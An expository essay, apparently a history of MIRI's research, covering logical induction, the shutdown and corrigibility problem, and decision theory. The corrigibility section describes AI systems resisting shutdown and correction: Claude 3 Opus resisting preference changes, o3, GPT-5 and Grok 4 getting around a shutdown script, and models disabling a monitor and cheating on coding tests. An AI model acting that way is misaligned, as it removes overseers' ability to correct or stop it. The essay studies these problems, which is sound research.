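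A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. On any given day, most sentences have been neither proved nor disproved, so the definition values the trader's cash and shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the proofs published by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

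Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a few dollars until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day, so its total profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true under every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10.

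The logical induction criterion is then a single sentence:

No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues call any computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion a logical inductor. The criterion relaxes a requirement from an older argument for the rules of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose beliefs break those rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can build such a set from any logical fact that the person has not worked out, so complete protection requires knowing all of logic. A logical inductor only has to withstand bookmakers with limited computing time.

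### How the algorithm finds the prices

For any deductive process, the algorithm computes prices that satisfy the criterion. Each day it does the following:

1. It lists the traders by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. It runs each program up to its limit and, if no valid strategy has appeared, treats the program as placing no order. Every efficiently computable trader is somewhere in this list. Trader number k starts on day k, so only a finite number are active at once.
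2. It caps their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a version that can never be more than b dollars down under any assignment that fits the proofs so far. It does this by shrinking orders that might overspend. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so the cap leaves it unchanged if b is large enough.
3. It merges all these versions into one trading firm, giving the version of trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink so fast that the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. But if any one trader gains without limit, so does the firm.
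4. It sets the day's prices so that the firm makes almost no money.

The last step relies on a fixed-point argument. Given some trial prices, each sentence's new price is its old price plus the number of shares the firm would order, cut off at 0 and 1. This raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, though adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense. Because the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't profit from either kind of trade.

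A computer may not be able to write down the exact fixed point, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days, the firm gains at most $1, so it does not exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, so no efficient trader does.

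### Pricing a distant digit of pi

In one example, the market prices ten new sentences each day, one for each possible value of some digit of pi. The digits are so far out that nobody can compute day n's digit until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues pick the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Suppose the price of "the digit is a 7" keeps returning to 5 cents. A trader can buy one share at that price, wait until the deductive process settles that digit, and then buy a share in a later one. Ten shares cost 50 cents, and about one of them pays out $1. The trader never has more than one unsettled share, yet its profits grow without limit, which the criterion rules out. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling instead. The price for day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows,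 and the same argument applies to the other nine values.

A different trader tracks the sum of the ten prices. If the sum is $1.20, the trader sells one share of each and later pays out $1, because exactly one of the ten sentences is true. This keeps the sum near $1 even if the digits follow a pattern.

The price of 10 cents holds only if no efficient strategy, including one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a set of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If someone found a fast way to predict the digits, some trader in the list would be using it, and the prices would change. The price is also temporary, since each sentence goes to $1 or $0 after the deductive process settles it.

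The theorem covers a long series of digits rather than a single digit. It doesn't guarantee that the price for the 87,653rd digit will be near 10 cents on any particular day.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues proved their other results the same way, by supposing that the prices lacked some good property and then describing a trader that would exploit the failure.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share when it was low and sell it when it was high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. Otherwise, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25,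 and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for a total of $1.

**Timely learning.** Suppose a fast program writes out a series of provable sentences whose proofs grow longer and longer. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, even if its proof will not appear for billions of days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy reading Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he could prove it. The theorem still holds if the market has to price n² sentences by day n, so the choice of day n for sentence n is arbitrary.

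**Calibration.** Consider the sentences in such a series that the market prices at about 80 cents on their day. If axioms can settle every sentence and the share of true ones approaches a fixed frequency, that frequency is about 80%. But the share may not settle. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of pi decides whether a whole block is true. Each new block should be priced at 50 cents, but after a block of a billion true sentences, far more than half of the sentences priced so far are true. The prices are still unbiased on any selection of sentences that leaves enough time to learn each answer before pricing the next.

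**Self-trust.** A logical inductor handles sentences about its own prices much as the probabilistic logic of 2013 does. If each sentence in a series states that its own price is below 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents. The inductor's current prices also reflect trust in its later ones. Roughly, its current probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will be above 95%, is at least about 95%. Löb's theorem rules out a comparable general principle for proofs. The rule for probabilities avoids contradiction because its 95% threshold is slightly blurred, as the traders' thresholds are.

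A logical inductor based on PA also comes to assign high probability to a limited form of PA's consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market gives a probability near 1 by day n to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols. Its probability that PA is consistent without any such limit stays below 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have only two of the seventeen properties on their list: a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten others turned out to follow. The researchers took this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, much as a single argument about bets supports the ordinary rules of probability.

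### Limits

All of these guarantees concern the long run. You could take a logical inductor, set every price to zero on the 23rd day, and still have a logical inductor, because prices on any finite number of days don't affect whether the criterion is met. So the theorems don't guarantee that today's prices are sensible.

There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. By checking deadlines and searching for proofs at the same time, you could find out whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do for a theory as strong as PA. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice, with a running time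 that Garrabrant and colleagues described as "abysmal", because it runs a growing number of traders and then finds prices by brute-force search.

Users can't direct the algorithm towards particular questions either. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot make it focus on related sentences. The algorithm also reveals little about how to invent theories. Einstein had to think of general relativity before the long-known oddities of Mercury's orbit could count in its favour, whereas the algorithm just works through every fast program for detecting patterns.

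Logical induction also gives no account of the counterfactuals that decision theory needs. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the 1994 proof, that assumption logically implies every statement. A logical inductor probably has reasonable conditional beliefs before a proof is found, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this.

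### How the idea arose

Garrabrant later recounted the events in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In 2013, as an outsider to MIRI, he started thinking about how to combine different probabilities for the same fact. That December he described a proposal to Demski, whom he took to be just a clever person at a local meetup. Demski was almost the only other person working on the question, and had a better proposal. In April 2014 they started a local group to study the question, but they gave up on Garrabrant's proposal before visiting MIRI in August.

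Garrabrant then set the group the Benford test. They failed to pass it for about six months, until he found an algorithm in March 2015 that he considered "really hacky and ugly". MIRI hired him as a contractor to write it up. From about May, he looked for one algorithm that both passed the test and had a coherent limit. He proposed inductive coherence as a step towards this in July and found a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test in November. He joined MIRI full time in December and passed a stronger version of the test in January 2016.

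The main idea came to Garrabrant in February 2016, while he was walking to work. He noticed that failing the Benford test and lacking a coherent limit were both ways of losing money to a gambler. Different kinds of gamblers could exploit the two faults, so a market that no gambler could beat would have neither. When he told his colleagues at the office, Jessica Taylor was the first to point out that they could use continuity to find the prices, as in the work on reflective oracles she had co-written the year before. By the end of that day, Garrabrant and Taylor had shown that such a market exists and that it met both goals. The team spent six more months cleaning up the theory, but the first version already had nearly all the properties in the published paper.

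This is the clearest case for calling agent foundations insight-limited. One person had the central idea and another supplied the missing step within hours, so more staff could hardly have sped up that day's work. Earlier work still mattered, because Garrabrant recognised the idea from the two partial results it combined, and Taylor's contribution came from a different MIRI problem. The ingredients were older than MIRI's work. Dutch book arguments date from the 1930s, and statisticians had used a related method, defensive forecasting, to choose predictions that a continuous betting strategy cannot beat.

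The idea came 66 years after Good's book, but only about two and a half years after Garrabrant began working on the problem and about ten months after he set the goal he reached in February. The 66-year figure overstates the problem's difficulty if Garrabrant was right that he and Demski were almost alone in their approach. More people working from different starting points might have found the idea sooner. Garrabrant and Demski met largely by chance, when Garrabrant had not even applied to attend a MIRI workshop.

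### What people have built on it

A shorter version of the paper came out in 2017 as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Later work has mostly interpreted the result or used it as a model. MIRI (2020) included Demski's essay "Radical Probabilism" in its review of the year's research. The essay explains how rational beliefs can change in ways that Bayes' theorem does not describe. Demski granted that one could see the essay as merely an explanation of logical induction, but thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective.

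Other researchers took different approaches. MIRI also reported a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel called infra-Bayesianism, which models a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth. It seemed applicable to several problems, including combining probability with logic. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) starts from the rule that two quantities should be treated as independent until someone argues that they are not. Such an estimator bases its answer on the arguments it receives about a particular quantity, whereas a logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, whether or not anyone can explain their success.

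By 2026 the result was part of the standard background. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites it, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents it as one answer to a limitation of FairBot, which can only find or fail to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate. An agent with a logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the opponent cooperating and revise it while the search for a proof continues. *What comes with cheap math?* describes research, done mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, that uses logical induction to model scientific progress and how AI systems improve.

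These are all theoretical uses, and no practical system based on logical induction is known. Garrabrant and colleagues never meant the algorithm for practical work. They compared it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run, although many successful statistical programs share its basic method of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complex ones. To test whether logical induction could be useful in the same way, they suggested choosing a narrow subject, a small set of very fast traders and an ordinary approximation method for finding prices, then checking whether the prices come to respect the logic of the subject. A programmer could try this without a new theory, so a shortage of ideas cannot fully explain why no practical version is known.

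## Corrigibility: a problem stated in 2015 and taken up by others

In 2016, MIRI gave its work on error tolerance the lowest score on its scale for the second year in a row. That work centred on corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. MIRI made little further progress, but researchers elsewhere took up the problem. Most of the newer ideas date from 2024 and 2025.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from the fact that programmers rarely specify a complicated goal correctly the first time. When an ordinary program misbehaves, they stop it and fix it. A system as capable as a person could foresee being stopped or changed and act to prevent it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and its goal stays the same.

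Penalties for deception or for blocking the off switch would only lead the system to look for loopholes. Soares and colleagues compared adding them to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element. They wanted a design with no incentive to resist correction.

### The shutdown problem

To make the question precise, Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a single shutdown button. They asked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, under which an agent that maximises its expected score meets five conditions:

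1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In the 2015 paper's model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers press the shutdown button, and then acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores how well it does its normal task, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The simplest design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

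Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, and the agent expects a 50% chance that its shutdown button will be pressed. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Disabling the button takes effort that reduces the task's value to 9, but the agent then gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button.

Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent now gets more from pressing the button (20) than from leaving it alone (15). An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something harmful to make its programmers press it.

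Setting the two rewards equal removes both incentives only until circumstances change. The agent again has a reason to protect itself if it wins a lottery that helps with its task, and a reason to press the button if it suffers a setback.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction that adjusts as the agent acts, an idea from Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong, an Oxford researcher and co-author of the 2015 paper, had imagined guarding an AI with explosives and a person holding the detonator. A capable AI would try to gain control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong asked how to make the AI indifferent to the detonation instead.

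In the 2015 version, a₁ is the agent's first action and E is an expected value:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The correction f gives the agent what it would expect to gain if nobody pressed the button, minus what it expects to gain from shutting down. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 10, and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because f does not depend on what the agent does afterwards.

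However, the agent has no reason to keep the button working or to pass it on to the systems it builds. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to the button takes a little time, which reduces the value of the task from 10 to 9.9. If they don't respond, a shutdown goes badly and U_S falls from 2 to −100.

With obedient machines, the correction f is 9.9 − 2 = 7.9, and the agent expects 9.9 whether or not someone presses the button. With disobedient machines, f is 10 + 100 = 110, and the agent expects 10 either way. It therefore builds the disobedient machines to gain 0.1 points, because f exactly offsets the shutdown outcome, however bad it is. A wiki entry also called *Utility indifference* traces a flaw in a similar formula to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility.

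The correction also rewards the agent for controlling when the button gets pressed. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the correction raises the agent's expected utility to 10, as if every toss had landed heads. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove any device that presses the button after heads.

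Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. If the agent received only what it would have earned on that toss without a button press, it would get nothing after tails, so the arm would not benefit it. But this would not give the agent a reason to build obedient machines.

The proposal met the condition about shutting down on request but failed the one about successors. In the coin example, the proposal also violates the conditions against causing and preventing a button press. The agent does pursue its normal goal, but it plans as though nobody will ever press the button.

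Soares and colleagues thought the successor problem was harder to fix, because two of their conditions conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a task maximiser until someone presses the button will give up its ability to shut down for any gain, however small. Telling it to put that ability above everything else would not work either, because it might use all its resources to check the button again and again. Even U_S, the utility function for shutting down, is hard to write down. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby by stopping all its machines at once.

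MIRI also took the problem to workshops. MIRI's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* says that the participants included several kinds of mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". It adds that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory, so the failure does not prove that no solution exists.

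MIRI's explanation is that corrigibility conflicts with what makes an agent capable. Solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's attempt to correct the agent is another obstacle. The argument rests on the failure of toy models, and it would be weaker if a different kind of agent avoided the difficulty.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell at Berkeley proposed such an agent in their 2017 off-switch game. In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much its human wants that action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

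Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and stops only harmful actions, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's choice gives it useful information. If the robot were certain the action was good, it would have nothing to learn from the human, and any chance of a mistaken press would be a reason to disable the switch.

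Soares and colleagues had already criticised this kind of approach in 2015. They imagined an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would test whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist people who wanted to switch it off to stop it drugging them. Ryan Carey developed the objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, CIRL being the cooperative learning framework behind the game. The paper gives examples in which a programming error in the robot's set of possible goals removes its reason to obey. Carey wanted obedience to depend on one small part that people could verify, rather than on a correct model of everything humans might value.

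Later work found that the result also depends on what the robot and the human each know. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof that even a robot with the right goal may resist shutdown if it has information that the human lacks. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objected that the robot must already be trying to maximise what the human wants, which nobody knows how to ensure. The game shows that a well-meaning, uncertain robot can have a reason to defer, but corrigibility matters most when the programmers got the robot's aims wrong.

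### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, restated the problem in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) as an engineering task for decision theorists. Thornley asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This version leaves out the successor condition.

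Thornley's main theorem covers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out its six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
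- It likes a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It does not mind if probability moves between outcomes it regards as equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. Thornley also proved that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence the button.

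An agent with no preference either way escapes this result. Utility indifference aims for an exact tie between outcomes, which the smallest change in either would break. A lack of preference can be more stable. For example, someone who can't rank two very different careers usually still can't if one of them pays an extra £1 a year. Thornley therefore proposed agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent tries to do as well as it can within any given lifespan but never prefers a longer lifespan to a shorter one.

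Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way on small grids, as Thorstad reports. The agents collect coins, and a button on the grid lets them delay the end of the game. Cullen and colleagues scored the agents' neutrality as

−Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length).

An agent scores 1 for neutrality if it makes the two possible game lengths equally likely, and 0 if it always chooses the longer game. The trained agents came close to the maximum both for neutrality and for the share of available coins they collected within each length.

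Thorstad objects mainly to how much the agent gives up by being neutral. In one example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the longer game offers more coins. The neutral agent still chooses the shorter game half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. Hudson objects that when the agent plans for a long life, it acts as if it were sure to have one, even if it has only a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command.

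Thorstad also questioned how much the theorem proves about dangerous AI. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down can change what an agent believes will happen if it continues, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it has defied one. This weakens the claim that agents resist shutdown by default, but only if the agent already has some concern for people, and a shutdown button is supposed to work even on an agent that has none.

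### Correction as the goal

Two other proposals change the agent's goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggested building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. An AI that became dangerously capable would use its new abilities to switch itself off, which would also warn its developers. The main danger, which Soares and colleagues had pointed out, is that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argued that developers could overcome this.

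Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, developed a broader version of corrigibility in 2024, in which the AI's only goal is to help its principal, the person or group in charge, understand, correct and control it. The AI keeps itself running only because a working tool is useful to the principal, and it carries out ordinary orders because giving orders is one way the principal controls it.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives examples of how a corrigible AI would act. If it finds a refrigerator door open, it closes the door and tells its principal, because the principal can easily warm the food later if that was the intention, but nobody can make spoiled food fresh again. If the principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry, it should not donate the tins to a food bank, because it would then be serving some other goal.

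If corrigibility is the AI's only goal, it has no separate task to protect, which removes the conflict that Soares and colleagues found between doing the task and preserving the ability to shut down. Potham and Harms also suggested that corrigibility may reinforce itself, since an AI that wants its principal to be able to correct it would help them find and fix its remaining flaws. If so, developers would only need to make the AI nearly corrigible to begin with.

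*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this hope, arguing that developers would still have to guarantee in advance that the AI keeps treating itself as possibly flawed while it learns and revises its own thinking. Potham and Harms offered a research plan rather than results, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that no result decides between this optimistic view and the fear that training produces AIs that protect their goals.

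### Nayebi's proof

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed to have answered the open question of 2015. The paper shows that no agent maximising a single, unrestricted reward can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. It then replaces that reward with five separate ones, which favour waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights ensure that the agent never sacrifices any of the first four for the task.

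In a simple case where the task is worth between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the theorem. The agent scores +1 on the first term if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off, so failing to wait lowers its score by 2 × 7 = 14 points. The other terms can raise the score by at most 13, so the best policy is always to wait.

The proof depends heavily on how Nayebi set up the problem:

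- **Waiting.** The agent defers because its highest-weighted reward is for deferring. The theorem shows that the other rewards cannot outweigh this one, but developers would still have to get the reward into a real system.
- **Successors.** Any agent that the original creates inherits the same five rewards by definition. This meets the condition that defeated utility indifference by assuming it.
- **Short horizons.** The version with many steps works as written only if each step counts for less than half as much as the one before, and one of the safety terms needs a lower limit still. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggested capping the rewards.
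- **Small errors.** The bound on the chance of failure is proportional to the errors in learning and planning, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step counts 40% as much as the one before, ten steps put a factor of more than 6,000 into the bound.

Nayebi was also clear that corrigibility does not guarantee a good outcome. A careless overseer who approves everything will approve harmful actions too.

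Other researchers have partly accepted the result. *The Oversight Game* describes Nayebi's framework as provably meeting the criteria. One reader of Nayebi's own summary, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, objected that an agent with ranked rewards would in practice consider only the top one unless it was certain how its actions would affect that reward. Nayebi replied that the safety rewards test only a single step and do not require long-range prediction. The reader then agreed that the formalism achieves its aim, but said the challenge was to build a real AI that is short-sighted enough about those rewards. *The Veto Variable*, written a year after Nayebi's paper, still describes how to design an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. The objections concern the proof's assumptions rather than any mistake in it, and the version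 of the problem that Nayebi solved assumes that successors will be obedient.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes almost any goal and changes how the agent is rewarded. First, the agent gets the option to refuse a correction without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent one. The reward for each action is then the value the action would have had if the agent had refused any correction, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only its immediate reward, but that reward includes a prediction of how well the original goal would be met later.

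Suppose an agent can either walk straight to a target, passing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or detour to a button that disables such requests. If it refuses any request, going straight is worth 10 and the detour is worth 9. After the transformation, going straight and accepting requests is worth 10 plus the bonus, which is more than any other choice, so the agent goes straight and shuts down if asked.

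Hudson proved that this makes a goal corrigible with no loss of performance until someone requests a correction, provided that the original goal does not include preserving itself. Hudson also tested the idea by describing the transformed goal in the prompts of three language models. The models were given coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. The share of cases in which they disabled the monitor fell from 73% to 1%, but they still tried to cheat about nine times out of ten.

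To extend the result to successors, the transformation must penalise actions that create incorrigible agents, which requires a known list of those actions. Hudson did not try to define them fully. The method also requires that every way of blocking corrections reduce the agent's reward at least slightly, and that the agent pursue the reward its designers wrote. Soares and colleagues worried about agents with unlimited foresight, and Hudson avoids much of their problem by giving the agent no reason to plan for its own future.

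### From proofs to training

AI companies have adopted corrigibility as an aim without waiting for a proof that their methods achieve it. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to put a high priority on not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Its reason is close to the one Soares and colleagues gave, that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Anthropic uses the document in training.

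Corrigibility became a practical issue in 2024, when researchers found that Claude 3 Opus would resist changes to its preferences. Some critics replied that the researchers would also have complained if the model had accepted any change, because such a model is easy to redirect toward harmful goals. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* answers that people working on AI safety had been asking for models that don't resist such changes for almost a decade. The critics still have a point about who controls the changes. Hudson warned that a corrigible AI can also be redirected to serve narrow private interests.

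Tests of resistance to shutdown have given mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that a script would soon shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad takes this to suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. MIRI's authors worry that training may produce behaviour that looks corrigible in tests but fails when the model is much more capable.

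### Who made the progress

| Approach | Authors | Date | Main change to the 2015 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 4 | 2015, from an idea of 2010 | None |
| Off-switch game | 4 | 2017 | The agent is unsure of its goal |
| Shutdown-seeking AI | 2 | 2024 | Shutdown is the only goal |
| Incomplete preferences | 1, later 5 | 2024–2025 | The agent does not rank lifespans |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | 1, later 2 | 2024–2025 | The agent has no separate task |
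| Five weighted rewards | 1 | 2025 | Successors are obedient by definition |
| Corrigibility transformation | 1 | 2025 | The agent seeks only immediate reward |

Three of the 2015 paper's four authors worked at MIRI. Of the people who developed the later approaches in the table, only Harms worked there. The others included philosophers and machine-learning researchers.

A prize contest brought in some of the new people. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* asked entrants who proposed solutions to explain how they dealt with the difficulties in the 2015 paper, and Open Philanthropy supported the contest with $75,000. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest*, it drew 118 entries on corrigibility and one other problem, and seven won final prizes. Thornley's theorems began as an entry, so a small grant helped produce one of the main lines of work on corrigibility. This suggests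 that MIRI's field had lacked people as well as ideas.

Having more people work on the original version of the problem did not help. Capable mathematicians tried at MIRI's workshops and found nothing. Later researchers got further by dropping or changing one of its requirements. Restating the problem helped most, and the restatements usually came from people new to it. Soares and colleagues had themselves suggested in 2015 that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they did not know what should replace it. MIRI's authors now also regret presenting the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown, and wish they had called it the preference-learning problem.

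Researchers have made the least progress on the successor condition. Thornley's version omits it, Nayebi's assumes it, and Hudson's relies on a list that nobody has written. Harms's proposal would cover successors if an AI could learn the right goal, but nobody has tested whether one can. Nobody has yet shown how to build a capable agent that pursues an ordinary task and also chooses, for its own reasons, to keep its successors correctable.

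## Decision theory: many philosophers, no agreement

Philosophers were arguing about decision theory long before MIRI existed, whereas they took up corrigibility only after MIRI had posed the problem. MIRI's 2014 agenda asked how a program should compare several actions when it will take only one, a question closely related to a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. If agent foundations stalled for lack of researchers, decision theory should have progressed more than the rest of the field.

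### Newcomb's problem

In the puzzle, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about your situation. If you take only the opaque box, there is a 99% chance that it is full, so this choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so by this theory you should take only the opaque box.

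Causal decision theory counts only what your action brings about. The predictor has already made its prediction, so your choice can't change the chance p that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better whatever p is, but people who reason this way usually leave with just $1,000.

Evidential decision theory does worse in another case. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner won't smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining wouldn't remove it. A causal reasoner smokes. Some philosophers have refined the evidential theory so that it permits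 smoking, but an agent who follows the refined versions also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

MIRI's researchers wanted a single rule that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. They drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and computer engineer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, both proposed around 2010. The best-known version is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out for philosophers in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent following this theory chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure.

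Yudkowsky and Soares compared the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If one showed a different sum, a working calculator elsewhere would show it too. They called this relation subjunctive dependence. The predictor's forecast depends on the agent's procedure in the same way, so the agent reasons that the opaque box is probably full if it takes only that box and probably empty if it takes both. It therefore takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes because the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

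The two cases also differ under causal decision theory. Suppose that before the forecast you could sign a binding contract to take only one box, and that before any cancer develops you could sign another never to smoke. A causal reasoner would sign the first, because it makes the million more likely, but refuse the second, because it doesn't make survival more likely.

Causal and evidential decision theory both fail in a case based on an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are safe, paying neither causes nor indicates any benefit to you, so both theories tell you to keep the money. The driver will probably foresee this and leave you behind. An agent using functional decision theory would pay, so it usually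 gets the ride.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) applies the same idea to chance events. The agent acts as it would have committed to act beforehand. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. After tails it asks you for $100, and after heads it gives you $300 if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. Paying now only loses money, but before the toss the plan to pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100. *Another attempt to explain UDT* justifies paying by arguing that your decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, so learning which one you are in makes no difference.

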